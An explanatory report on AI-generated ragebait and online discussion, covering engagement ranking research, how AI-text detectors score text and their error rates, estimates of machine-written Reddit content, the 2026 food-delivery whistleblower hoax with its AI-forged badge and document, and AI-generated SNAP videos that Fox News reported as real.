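# AI-generated content and online discussion: ragebait, accusations of machine authorship, and divided forums

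## What ragebait and AI accusations are, and how AI text is measured

Ragebait is online content made to provoke anger, because angry reactions bring views, votes or money. In a typical example, a man on video rinses a cooked steak under the tap and recommends the method as if he means it. Thousands of people post angry comments, and the platform counts each of them as an interested viewer. Ragebait is older than generative AI, the software that produces text, pictures or video on request. But generative AI has made ragebait much cheaper to produce, and it has also led people to argue about whether a given post has a human author.

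AI slop is a derogatory term for AI-made material that looks low in effort or quality, such as the pictures of crying grandmothers with birthday cakes that a page might post forty times a day. Readers now also use the term for writing they only suspect is AI-made. An AI accusation is a public claim that a machine wrote a particular post or comment, whether or not it did. For example, someone might reply to a woman's post about her divorce by saying that ChatGPT wrote it. A flame war is an argument in which hostile replies provoke more hostile replies until nobody is discussing the original subject, as when a disagreement about bicycle lock brands turns into insults about each other's intelligence.

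### Votes, moderators and engagement ranking

Most of the evidence on AI text in discussions comes from Reddit, a large collection of topic forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Users post, comment on each other's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down, which affects what later readers see first. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules and delete what breaks them. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) focuses on r/RealOrAI, where members submit pictures, videos and sound clips and decide together whether each one is real. Rule 3 of that subreddit requires anyone who calls an item AI-generated to explain why.

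On most large platforms an algorithm also decides the order of the feed. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), it largely picks the items that people seem likely to view, click, watch or answer. This is called engagement ranking. X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish much of its code for this, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced that code backwards from the finished feed. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Models then estimate how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, and filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe.

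An analyst who read X's 2023 code release found a file that gave one reply the weight of 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author then responded to it. Nobody outside X knows whether similar weights still apply. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or value that X has not released, and the ranking components are among the hardest to inspect. If the old weights are even roughly right, a post that starts an argument has a large advantage over one that people quietly like, because angry replies count as replies.

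Comments seem to make posts more visible on Reddit too. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) audited r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts, using 10,000 posts over 11 months. Posts with many comments and recent activity stayed on the feed longer and climbed higher, and the posts at the top had a larger share of undesired comments than those lower down. Undesired comments may help a post rise, or the post's prominence may bring them in by attracting a larger and rougher crowd.

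The most direct measurement of anger comes from Twitter. Milli and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets that the engagement algorithm chose with those in a newest-first timeline. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. Users said they valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the political tweets in the newest-first timeline.

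*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) has somewhat newer data, from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The study ran 1,120 artificial accounts on X. A language model, GPT-4o, operated each account as one of 14 political and social characters, liking posts, following people or scrolling past, and every account read both the For You feed and the newest-first "Following" feed. Toxic posts, meaning those a standard classifier scores as rude or hostile, were 39% more common in For You, with a wide margin of error (14% to 70%). Their share was still small, rising from 3.9% in Following to about 5.4% in For You. Posts that set social groups against each other were 32% more common. For You showed left-leaning accounts 80% more toxic posts than Following did, but showed right-leaning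 accounts no detectable increase. All the accounts were new, and the month was unusually political. Because For You includes posts by strangers and Following does not, the comparison measures the effect of switching feeds, which differs slightly from the effect of ranking alone.

It is less clear whether such feeds change how people feel about each other. Stray and colleagues gave 9,386 volunteers a browser extension, which for most of them rearranged their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months by promoting posts that bridge political divides, demoting toxic ones or adding news. Affective polarisation, the dislike that opposing groups feel for each other, fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. Several earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on it. There is good evidence that engagement ranking on X shows people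 more hostile posts, which is enough to bring ragebait its views, but only thin evidence that it makes people much more hostile.

### Why cheap production matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one post in 500 catches on and earns its maker $100, while the rest earn nothing. A person who spends ten minutes writing each post works about 83 hours for that $100, or about $1.20 an hour, which is less than almost any job pays. If a language model writes the posts and the maker spends five seconds copying and clicking for each one, all 500 take about 42 minutes.

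The model's fee adds little to the cost of a machine-written post. To test their detectors in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had four commercial models write about 2,400 Reddit posts and comments. They paid less than $10 in total, or under half a cent each. With five seconds of the maker's time at $12 an hour, a machine-written post costs about two cents, compared with the 20 cents it earns on average. Machine-written posts could be nearly ten times less likely to catch on than human ones and still make a profit.

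Someone who spends ten minutes writing a post has to believe it has a decent chance of success, but someone who spends five seconds can post without expecting any particular one to succeed. The 499 failures then mainly burden the moderators who must delete them and the readers who must scroll past them. The example leaves out bans and competition from other people doing the same thing. Both lower the return, but they would have to lower it a lot to make posting not worthwhile.

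### How a detector scores a text

An AI-text detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled samples of human and machine writing. Others need no samples and rely on how language models produce text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and usually picks one of the likely ones. Another language model therefore tends to rate the words in machine-written text as likely, while people more often choose words it would rate as unlikely.

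Fast-DetectGPT, a detector of this second sort, scores how predictable a text is to a small language model. For each word in the text, the model computes the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word, and these logarithms add up to a total, A. E is the total expected if every word had been drawn from the model's own predictions, and S is the standard deviation of that total. The score is (A − E) / S. A high score means that the text is more predictable than the model's own random choices would be, which is typical of machine writing. Ibrahim and Zaki ran Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit posts from before ChatGPT and got an average of −0.11, with a spread of about 1. Posts that GPT-4o wrote on request averaged +2.37. The two groups are well apart, but their scores overlap at the edges, and a yes-or-no verdict requires a cutoff somewhere in the overlap.

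The choice of threshold matters because machine-written posts are usually a small minority. In another invented case, a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 comments, a base rate of 1%. A loose threshold catches 80 of the 100 but also flags 1% of the human comments, which is 99 of them. More than half of the 179 flagged comments are then false positives, meaning human writing wrongly judged to be machine-made. A strict threshold might flag only one human comment in a thousand, about ten in all, but catch just 40 of the machine-written ones. About four in five of the flagged comments are then machine-written, but the researcher misses 60 others and reports a total of about 50, half the true number.

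The standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. With the loose threshold, that gives (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 1%, which is the true share. The correction requires knowing both rates for the kind of writing in question, and they vary with the topic, the length of the text and the writer. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by writers who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general, though a machine may have written some of the newer ones. Researchers who do not trust their error rates often choose a strict threshold instead and present the result as a minimum.

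### How much of Reddit a machine wrote

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) took this cautious route in *Machines in the Crowd?*, the first large study of machine-written text on Reddit to look at where the text appears and how readers receive it. They picked 51 of the thousand largest subreddits, sorted them into five types, and collected everything posted there from January 2022 to December 2024, including 38 million comments. Fast-DetectGPT works poorly on short texts, so they kept only the 9 million comments with at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is somewhat under 200 words. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of 0.99 or more.

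On that standard machine-written comments were rare overall, with peaks in particular places:

| Type of community | Highest monthly share of long comments | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.46% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
| Social support and advice | 7.69% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 6.33% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Casual chat | 3.13% | r/funny, May 2023 |
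| Discussion | 1.28% | r/politics, September 2023 |

Each row gives the highest monthly figure for any subreddit of its type, so these figures are well above average. The figure is low for discussion forums, where people go to argue. La Cava and colleagues suppose that people who want to express their own opinions have little use for a machine that would do it for them. About 2% of active users produced all of the AI-generated text.

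The peak for r/teenagers in the top row, the highest in the study, may be partly an artefact. The detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT existed, and when the researchers looked at them, they found repetitive text without punctuation. They attribute it to primitive earlier software, but it could as easily be teenagers pasting the same phrase over and over. The detector measures how predictable text is, and repetition is very predictable.

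La Cava and colleagues also asked whether readers reward or punish machine-written comments. They compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of machine-written and human comments within the same subreddit and month, wherever there were at least 50 of each. They found no consistent difference in 76 of the 102 comparisons. Machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the remaining 26, and the one exception was r/worldnews in June 2023. The advantage was moderate. In r/relationship_advice, which supplied ten of the cases, a randomly chosen machine-written comment scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 28 percentage points more often than it scored lower. Seven more of the cases come from r/teenagers, some from before ChatGPT's release, and deserve the same suspicion as before.

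Matching on subreddit and month is also weak, as the researchers admit, because it ignores the topic and the author's popularity. The machine comments were also longer. Unlike the comments, most posts that open a thread showed no difference, and where there was one, the machine-written posts more often scored lower. But in r/AITAH, where people describe a personal quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong, machine-written posts scored slightly higher in four quarters. A higher score is most worrying in that subreddit because an invented quarrel is about the easiest ragebait to write.

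In discussion forums, the machine-written comments that the detector caught expressed less conflict than human comments and more admiration for the other person, much like a chatbot's replies. But the detector may miss text from a model told to sound like an irritated Redditor, so this finding describes people who don't disguise their AI text better than those who do.

These data end in December 2024. Most of the peaks fall in 2023, possibly because the novelty wore off or because the detector doesn't recognise text from newer models.

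Ibrahim and Zaki, writing in September 2026, extend the evidence to November 2025, and their tests give the second explanation some support. They mainly wanted to know whether people had stopped asking each other for help on Reddit now that they could ask a chatbot, and found that they had not. To check that machine-written posts were not hiding a decline, they used a detector to score posts and comments from up to 149 communities, comparing January 2021 to November 2022 with January 2024 to November 2025. They tested whether communities' average scores had moved further in informational subreddits, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, than in hobby subreddits such as r/knitting, and did not label individual texts as machine-written. This comparison cancels out any constant bias the detector has against particular writers.

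The average score of informational posts rose by 0.053 relative to the hobby forums. Average scores fell in both groups, but they fell further in the hobby forums. Posts by GPT-4o score 2.48 higher than human ones, so the relative rise corresponds to 0.053 / 2.48, or about 2 extra machine-written posts in every hundred. Using the harder-to-detect models for this comparison gives about 3. The margins of error are wide, running from nearly zero to above 6 under the least favourable assumption. The method can estimate only the difference in how fast the two groups changed, not the total share of machine-written posts in either.

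The researchers found no such rise in comments. Using a second detector, Binoculars, they estimated a change of −0.5 percentage points, with a range from −3.0 to +2.2. But they also showed that detectors have trouble telling machine-written comments from human ones. Fast-DetectGPT gave a machine-written comment a higher score than a human one 79% of the time for GPT-4o, 66% for Claude Sonnet 4, 59% for DeepSeek-V3, and 55% for GLM-5.2, the newest of the four models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Binoculars did better on all four but still struggled with the last two. The finding about comments therefore covers older or more recognisable models, and doesn't show how many comments people write with the others.

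### Why every count is uncertain

Newer and larger estimates exist, but they are for web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined more than 5 million pages and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, a share rising by about 8 percentage points a year. They measured how often their detectors raise false alarms by using pages from before 2022, when almost all positive results had to be false, and how often the detectors miss AI text by using samples of known machine text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, reports signs of AI writing on one in ten English-language pages. Both teams used the same public web archive and the same free detector, but Pew counted the pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for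 its errors and reweighted their sample. Such choices can make the difference between 10% and 24%, which suggests that these estimates are quite uncertain.

Neither figure applies to forums. Visokay and colleagues state that no conclusions about social platforms can be drawn from their estimate, since many of those platforms block the archive's crawler. They also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which rules out most individual comments.

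Pangram, the company behind that free detector, collected figures for Reddit from users of its browser extension between April and June 2026. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*, the company rated 3% of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13% of longer ones. These percentages are weak evidence, because Pangram sells detection and people who install a detector are not typical readers. The finding that longer posts are more often AI-generated is more believable. It would mean that studies of long comments overstate the share of machine writing among comments in general, even where they understate it among long ones.

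Short text is the most persistent problem for AI detectors. They add up small signals from how surprising each word is, and a two-line reply has too few words for this to work. La Cava and colleagues discarded three-quarters of their comments for this reason, yet most quarrels happen in short comments. Lowering the detection threshold does not help, because nobody knows the right one. When the same researchers lowered theirs from 0.99 to 0.95, their estimate doubled.

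Edited text is also hard to measure, partly because it is unclear whether a lightly corrected comment should count as machine-written. A person may write a comment and have a chatbot correct the grammar, or have the chatbot draft it and then roughen the wording. Visokay and colleagues count AI-edited pages along with fully generated ones. Ibrahim and Zaki calibrated their detectors on text straight from the model, and they note that people post a broader mixture, some of it disguised by human editing. Two careful studies can reach very different results simply because they define machine-written text differently.

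Pew Research Center points out that a detector can misjudge individual documents and still reveal real patterns across hundreds of thousands of them. An accuser on a forum is judging one comment, often a short one, with no record of how often they have been wrong before. Readers are also generally poor at recognizing machine text by eye.

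## The food-delivery whistleblower and other invented stories on Reddit

On 2 January 2026, a new account named Trowaway_whistleblow posted in r/confession, a subreddit where people admit to things anonymously. The author claimed to be a software engineer leaving an unnamed major food-delivery company, and to be writing on a burner laptop from a public library.

The worst accusation concerned a "desperation score". Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* quotes the passage, in which the poster claimed that the company tracked when couriers logged on and how readily they took badly paid work. If a courier accepted every $3 order immediately, the app stopped offering that person well-paid ones, because there was no point in paying $15 to someone who would do the job for $6. Those orders went to casual drivers, to keep them interested. *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’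 claim* (Pringle, 2026) also lists the accusations that managers called couriers "human assets" and slowed ordinary deliveries by five to ten minutes so that paid "priority" orders would look quick. The post ended with the words "I'm drunk and I'm angry."

The post reached Reddit's front page and received at least 86,000 upvotes, about 5,000 comments and more than 1,000 pieces of Reddit gold, a token users can spend on premium features. A screenshot on X got more than 36 million views. People who saw only the screenshot missed the doubts that Reddit users were posting under the original.

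DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, responded on X on 3 January, although nobody had named his company. He wrote that the post did not describe DoorDash and that he would fire anyone who tolerated such a culture. Andrew Macdonald of Uber suspected that the post was made up, and Grubhub denied it too. DoorDash also published a rebuttal on its website. According to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), the company wrote it partly so that chatbots could draw on its side of the story.

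### How the hoax came apart

Casey Newton, the founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, saw the post that weekend and messaged its author, who replied nine minutes later on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Newton asked for proof of identity and got a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge. The next morning the whistleblower sent him an 18-page document marked "Confidential" on every page, supposedly written by Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group". It was full of charts and formulas, and Newton admits it fooled him at first.

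The document supported the post too well, because it was meant to be a technical paper on the scoring system but also confirmed accusations that had nothing to do with scoring. Near the end, it described plans to find distressed drivers through their Apple Watches and to listen for crying through their phones. The whistleblower told Newton that other reporters had the document and asked when he would publish, but could not point him to any of them. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the whistleblower said goodbye and deleted the Signal account a few hours later. The Reddit post later disappeared.

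The evidence that AI was involved is strongest for the badge. Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in pictures its models produce, and its chatbot Gemini can check for it. Newton uploaded the picture of the badge, and Gemini's check indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it. This is better evidence than a detector's score because the check looks for a signal that Google deliberately adds. In principle, someone could have run a photo of a real badge through Google's editing tools, but Uber told The Verge, a technology news site, that Uber Eats-branded badges do not exist.

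To check the document, Newton relied on a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who found various mistakes in it. The engineer said such companies write up their experiments in narrow reports and do not put sinister plans on paper. This is good evidence that the document was forged, but it doesn't show that AI wrote it. AI is still the most likely explanation, since few people would spend days writing 18 pages of fake mathematics to fool a reporter.

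The case that AI wrote the post itself is weaker. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* quotes a report by The Verge, which ran the 586-word post through eight tools. Three dedicated detectors (Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram) rated the text as probably AI-generated, and two others (ZeroGPT and QuillBot) rated it as human. The other three tools were general chatbots. Gemini's and Claude's answers leaned towards AI, and ChatGPT's was inconclusive. Chatbots have no special ability to recognise machine text, so the useful result is the three-to-two split among the detectors. The post was at least long enough for them to work with.

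The style also suggests that a chatbot was involved. Reddit users noticed that the post was in much better English than its author's replies to comments, and the messages to Newton contained errors such as "informatin". A chatbot may have written the post or tidied up a draft by someone who spells badly.

Whether a machine wrote the post is a separate question from whether its accusations are true. Several Slashdot readers pointed out that an engineer who goes to a library to avoid being traced might well ask a chatbot to disguise their writing style. The forged evidence is a much stronger reason to doubt the story than any detector result. The companies' denials are a weaker reason than the forgery, because a guilty company would probably have issued the same ones.

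One accusation, about priority delivery, was partly checked. Harry Campbell, who runs a website for gig drivers, pointed out that when a courier carries several orders, customers who pay for priority get their food first. Restaurant Business' *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve* reports this as proof that the post was wrong on this point. It shows that the fee buys something, but a company could deliver priority orders first and still slow down everyone else's.

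### Why people believed it

Delivery companies had done things similar to what the post described. Newton mentions that DoorDash had taken drivers' tips and that Uber had used a secret tool called Greyball to evade law enforcement. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* describes pay structures in which customers' tips covered part of drivers' base pay, so larger tips saved the company money. Pringle notes that a California law made this practice illegal in 2026.

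The dispute over tips was also still going on. After couriers in New York won a guaranteed minimum wage, DoorDash and Uber raised their fees and began asking for tips only after delivery. The city passed a law to move the request back to the start of the order, and the two companies sued in December 2025, a few weeks before the hoax. Los Deliveristas Unidos, which represents the city's delivery workers, told Restaurant Business that the hoax's claims were disturbing because they fitted a pattern its members knew well.

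Couriers cannot see how the apps set pay, so they could not rule out a desperation score from experience. A courier who got a run of bad orders might even take it as confirmation. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) attributes the post's wide spread to a common belief that algorithms secretly cheat consumers, and reports that some news outlets lent it credibility before reporters exposed the forged evidence.

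The companies' record can also be a reason to treat new accusations with more suspicion. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* argues that there is already plenty of evidence of exploitation in gig work, and that spreading a doubtful story undermines the documented failures. The risk is probably real, because a company that has disproved one viral accusation can mention it whenever the next one appears.

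Alex Schultz of the news site Hard Reset, quoted in Pixel Envy, also exchanged messages with the whistleblower and thinks the aim was to defame Uber Eats. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes a newsletter about digital deception, assumed it was a prank. The post named no company, but the badge and the document both pointed to Uber, which fits Schultz's explanation a little better.

### What forged documents do to a reporter's week

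Forged leaks are much older than language models. Newton recalls the false papers about George W. Bush's military service that CBS broadcast in 2004, and the mixture of real and fake emails that Russian military intelligence leaked before the 2017 French election. He writes that for most of his career, a document like the whistleblower's would have looked credible largely because it would have taken so long to produce. AI can now generate the report in minutes and the badge in seconds.

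The length of a document used to be evidence that it was real, because hardly anyone would spend a week on a forgery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reporter receives eleven long internal documents from strangers in a year, ten real and one forged. If forging then takes almost no effort and 30 fakes arrive instead of one, the reporter has to check 40 documents to find the same ten real leaks. At a day each, that takes 40 days instead of eleven. Honest sources also suffer, because a stranger's document would then have only a one-in-four chance of being real.

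Mantzarlis made the same point about this case, telling Newton that the invented story had taken time away from real leads. He added that Russian influence operations send reporters bogus material to divert them in this way. At least three newsrooms (Platformer, The Verge and Hard Reset) corresponded with the whistleblower.

Newton's checks worked, and the watermark check was the quickest. It worked because the forger happened to use Google's model, and a picture from a tool that leaves no watermark would have passed it. Asking for a colleague who could confirm the story takes longer, but it does not depend on which software the forger used.

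### Quarrels for strangers to judge

r/AmItheAsshole is a forum for the same sort of personal quarrels as r/AITAH, with stricter moderation. Reagle (2025), in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, traces it to 2013, when its creators started their own forum because r/AskReddit kept rejecting their question. By 2022 Reddit was calling it the most-viewed community on the platform.

Moderators complain that chatbots now write many of the stock quarrels in such forums, about brides with absurd demands, interfering relatives and passengers who will not give up an aeroplane seat. These stories are harder to expose than the delivery hoax because there is no badge to test, no company to issue a denial and no way to contact the people described. A moderator can examine only the story, its wording and the account that posted it.

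A story's wording is a poor guide to whether AI wrote it, as an amateur test shows. In Datomancer's *how much of reddit is just ai slop* (2025), a blogger had ChatGPT write a story about a bride who bans her future mother-in-law from planning meetings for secretly reprinting the wedding invitations with her own phone number on them. Three commercial detectors classified the story as human-written. The blogger then wrote a simple scoring program, which did flag the story, and ran it on 996 of the year's most popular posts from r/AmItheAsshole.

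The headline result was that 23% of the posts were potentially AI-written. But the program rated only 46 posts, just under 5% of the total, as likely or very likely to be AI. It put the other 188 flagged posts in a band labelled "Needs Review". Quotation marks and dashes make up 90% of the score, and an account of a family argument is naturally full of quotations. The blogger had first tried the program on only one human story and one machine story, and says that the analysis is "almost certainly wrong", so neither percentage is much use as an estimate of how many posts were AI-written.

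Readers can also spot a fake by its plot. Laura Michet, a blogger who read many of these sagas, lists the usual signs in *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit*. A surveillance camera happens to record the misdeed perfectly. Divorces go through in weeks. A friend who had no reason to be in the first instalment turns up later as the narrator's new love. Villains persecute the hero unreasonably and then beg for forgiveness. Michet also notices that plots follow whatever people are currently angry about, often involving brides, mothers or queer people.

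She never mentions AI, and her signs would identify a story invented by a person as easily as one invented by a chatbot. They would miss a true story that its author had asked a chatbot to tidy up. A forum that bans invented stories therefore needs to look for different things than a forum that bans AI writing, even if many posts break both rules.

AI-generated content adds to moderators' ordinary work. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restrict AI content, and found that they worried about the quality of posts, relations between members and whether the restrictions could be enforced. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human*, describes moderating r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history. Her team used to assess whether an answer was good, and now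 also has to assess whether a person wrote it. They sometimes get this wrong and ban real people. She adds that Reddit's voting favours the earliest answers, which gives an advantage to anyone who can produce one in seconds.

### What a poster gains

Upvotes add to an account's karma, a public score of how well its posts and comments have done. Karma makes an account look established, and a new account can gain it quickly by starting an argument that thousands of people vote on.

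Datomancer suggests that some posters build up accounts to sell to scammers or propagandists, but calls this only one of several plausible motives. There is better evidence that covert operators want accounts with an innocent history. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021), a study that predates ChatGPT, examined Reddit accounts that worked for state-sponsored troll operations and found that some posted amusing pictures of dogs to blend in. It also describes a known troll account and a suspected one working together in r/worldnews to stage a controversy for real users to join. The study does not show that anyone bought these accounts, and the size of the trade remains unclear.

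Marketers have a newer reason to want convincing Reddit accounts. Chatbots cite Reddit more than almost any other source, according to company executives and outside studies mentioned in Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). If what looks like an ordinary user praises a mattress on Reddit, a chatbot may later repeat the recommendation to people who have never visited the site. An account with years of posts about family quarrels is more believable than one created yesterday, which is part of the problem Reddit's account checks of March 2026 were meant to address.

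Reddit also pays some users directly through a programme that converts gold and karma into cash. Nobody has shown that the delivery hoaxer received any money for those thousand pieces of gold.

Retelling the stories elsewhere may make more money. Reagle counts dozens of podcasts, blogs and video channels that do this. One YouTube narrator had 180 million views, and a TikTok channel with a synthetic voice had 3.5 million followers. Tutorials explain how to set up such a channel. Narrators do not have to write the stories themselves, but someone who does both can post several quarrels, see which ones catch on, and make videos of those.

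Some people probably invent these stories for fun. Michet suspects that many authors enjoy an audience that plays along, and that many readers know the stories are false and don't mind, because an impossible dilemma gives them more to argue about than a real one.

### How much of this is new

r/AmItheAsshole was already enormous before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so AI did not create the audience for these stories. Nor is there a count of invented stories from before that date to compare with today's. Even a reliable count of machine-written posts would not settle the matter, because some people who now use a chatbot to invent a quarrel would once have typed it themselves.

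Existing counts of machine-written posts are low. In the data that La Cava and colleagues collected up to the end of 2024, the highest share for any advice or support forum was 4.16% of long posts, in r/tifu, where people confess to embarrassing mistakes. Forums of this type, which include r/AITAH, supplied 71% of the machine-written posts but 81% of all the long posts in the study, so machine-written posts were slightly rarer there than elsewhere. The count is a cautious minimum, and moderators also delete some machine-written posts, so a low share can partly reflect their work. One estimate puts AI content on Reddit at only about 5%, which Gilbert credits to moderators.

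Even if invented quarrels became more common after 2022, that alone would not show that AI was the cause. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their comparison of subreddits at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. They found that different kinds of community were already diverging at about the rate that published estimates attribute to ChatGPT. Their largest result, an 18% fall in posts to forums for idle curiosity, matched a trend that had begun before ChatGPT existed. Their study was about requests for help, but a claim that AI caused a rise in invented quarrels would need the same kind of check.

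It is also unclear whether chatbots write better ragebait than people do. Machine-written posts scored slightly higher than human ones in r/AITAH, and they also scored higher in r/offmychest, where people share what is troubling them. In r/tifu, they scored lower in the only quarter with a clear difference. These comparisons cannot separate true stories from invented ones.

The clearest change is in the supporting evidence a hoaxer can offer. Anyone could have written the 586-word r/confession post in an evening, and readers spread it without seeing any proof. The badge and the 18 pages would once have taken real skill and time to fake. The hoaxer sent them privately to journalists, so they didn't help the post win upvotes, but they nearly got it reported as verified news.

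## AI videos of food-stamp recipients, autumn 2025

Two months before the food-delivery hoax, Fox News reported AI-generated videos as fact. The videos were about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer Americans buy food. People still call the benefits food stamps, although they now arrive on an electronic benefit transfer (EBT) card. About 42 million people receive SNAP benefits, according to KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*. Wilkins, in *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People*, puts the average payment at $177 per person per month.

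Much of the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025 because Congress had not agreed on its funding, which put November's SNAP payments at risk. After an order from federal judges on 31 October, the Trump administration planned to pay half of the November benefits. The administration then said it would cut the maximum benefit by 35% instead, according to HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online*. The videos spread while recipients waited to find out how much they would get.

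### What the videos showed

In the best-documented clip, which lasts 15 seconds, a reporter holding a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone interviews a woman on a pavement. She says she gets over $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells $2,000 worth for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. In *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Duke (2025) traced the clip to the TikTok account what.if1411, which posted it on 28 October. The caption included the tag #AI, the post carried an "AI-generated" label, and the account's profile described "the channel of possibilities".

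Copies on other platforms had no such label. A since-deleted TikTok post of the clip drew nearly 500,000 views, and AfroTech, a technology news site, reported a total of more than 1.7 million. Mila Joy, a right-wing influencer with 427,000 followers on X, responded to the clip with "What an absolute SCAM."

KFF, a health-policy organisation that monitors social media, found several other AI videos that reached millions of views within days. Most showed Black women arguing with shop staff about their benefits, stealing groceries or boasting about living on public money. They revived the "welfare queen" stereotype of the 1970s and 1980s, which grew out of Ronald Reagan's speeches about Linda Taylor, a Chicago woman who had defrauded the welfare system. HuffPost cites figures from 2020 in which 44.6% of adult SNAP recipients were white and 27% were Black, and a 2018 report to Congress in which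 investigators had established fraud by a recipient in about 14 of every 10,000 households. That rate excludes undetected fraud, but the woman's story is implausible whatever the true rate, because the maximum benefit for a family of seven was $1,571 a month.

That last figure comes from Miller (2025), in *Fact Check*, on the same site. Miller examined a very similar video made without AI. In August 2025 a real woman on TikTok complained that the government had cut her benefits from $4,300 a month to $19, and said she refused to get a job. In January, after finding her own face in a YouTube video about a "welfare fraudster", she had explained that 95% of her videos were satire. AI removed the need for a performer, but it did not create this kind of ragebait. The AI versions also predate Sora 2, the OpenAI video generator released on 30 September 2025 that people used for many of the autumn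 clips. Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women* dates one of the EBT videos to July.

Some clips mocked Trump supporters. One from 3 November shows them queuing at a food bank without their red hats. The Root's *How This A.I. ‘Karen’ on SNAP Has The Internet In Shambles* describes an invented Trump voter who has lost her benefits and regrets her vote.

### Fox News and its correction

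On the afternoon of 31 October, Fox News published an online article headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* compares the original article with a later version. The original presented quotes from TikTok videos as the words of real recipients. One woman asked how she was supposed to feed her seven children, and another said taxpayers were responsible for looking after hers. The article also reported that Brett Cooper, a Fox contributor, had called one video "insane" on her YouTube channel. According to Blavity, a news site for Black readers, people had been pointing out for days that similar videos were fake.

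After online commenters noticed the mistake, Fox changed the headline to "AI Videos of SNAP Beneficiaries Complaining About Cuts Go Viral" and removed Cooper's reaction. In an editor's note at the bottom, Fox wrote that it had reported on apparently AI-generated videos "without noting that". Techdirt's *Fox News Fell For AI-Generated Rage Bait* objects that Fox kept the same web address and timestamp, and that the note misdescribes the error. The objection is fair, because Fox had told readers in the original headline that real people were threatening to rob shops, which goes beyond leaving out a detail about some videos. Fox later took the article down.

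The correction probably introduced another error. Fox kept the quotation about taxpayers and now described that video, too, as apparently AI-generated. But HuffPost reports that the woman in it was real, and that someone had edited the clip to hide the fact that she was joking. If HuffPost is right, Fox, which had first mistaken AI-generated women for real ones, then produced a false positive by labeling a real woman as AI-generated. That label also hid the deceptive editing. Futurism, which published Wilkins's article, also had to correct its account of which videos were AI.

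### Why the labels did not help much

The food-bank video had an AI label from its creator and a visible Sora watermark, but Thompson (2025), in *Fact Check*, still had to explain that it was not real. *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a New York Times investigation republished by Malaysia's *The Star*, describes a clearer example from India, a clip in which a man on a street appears to cook biryani with gutter water. The clip had a Sora watermark and its creator said it was AI-generated, but accounts on X and Facebook shared it widely and commented as if it were real.

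Labels that identify videos as AI-generated can be lost or hidden. TikTok attaches its label to the post, so anyone who downloads the clip and uploads it elsewhere leaves the label behind. Sora's watermark is part of the picture and survives copying, but posters can cover it. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes an account that placed text over all three spots where Sora's watermark appears. One of its videos, a fake immigration raid on Walmart employees, had 4 million views. Sora also stored invisible information about a video's origin in the file. Platforms could read this information, but editing or resharing the video can remove it.

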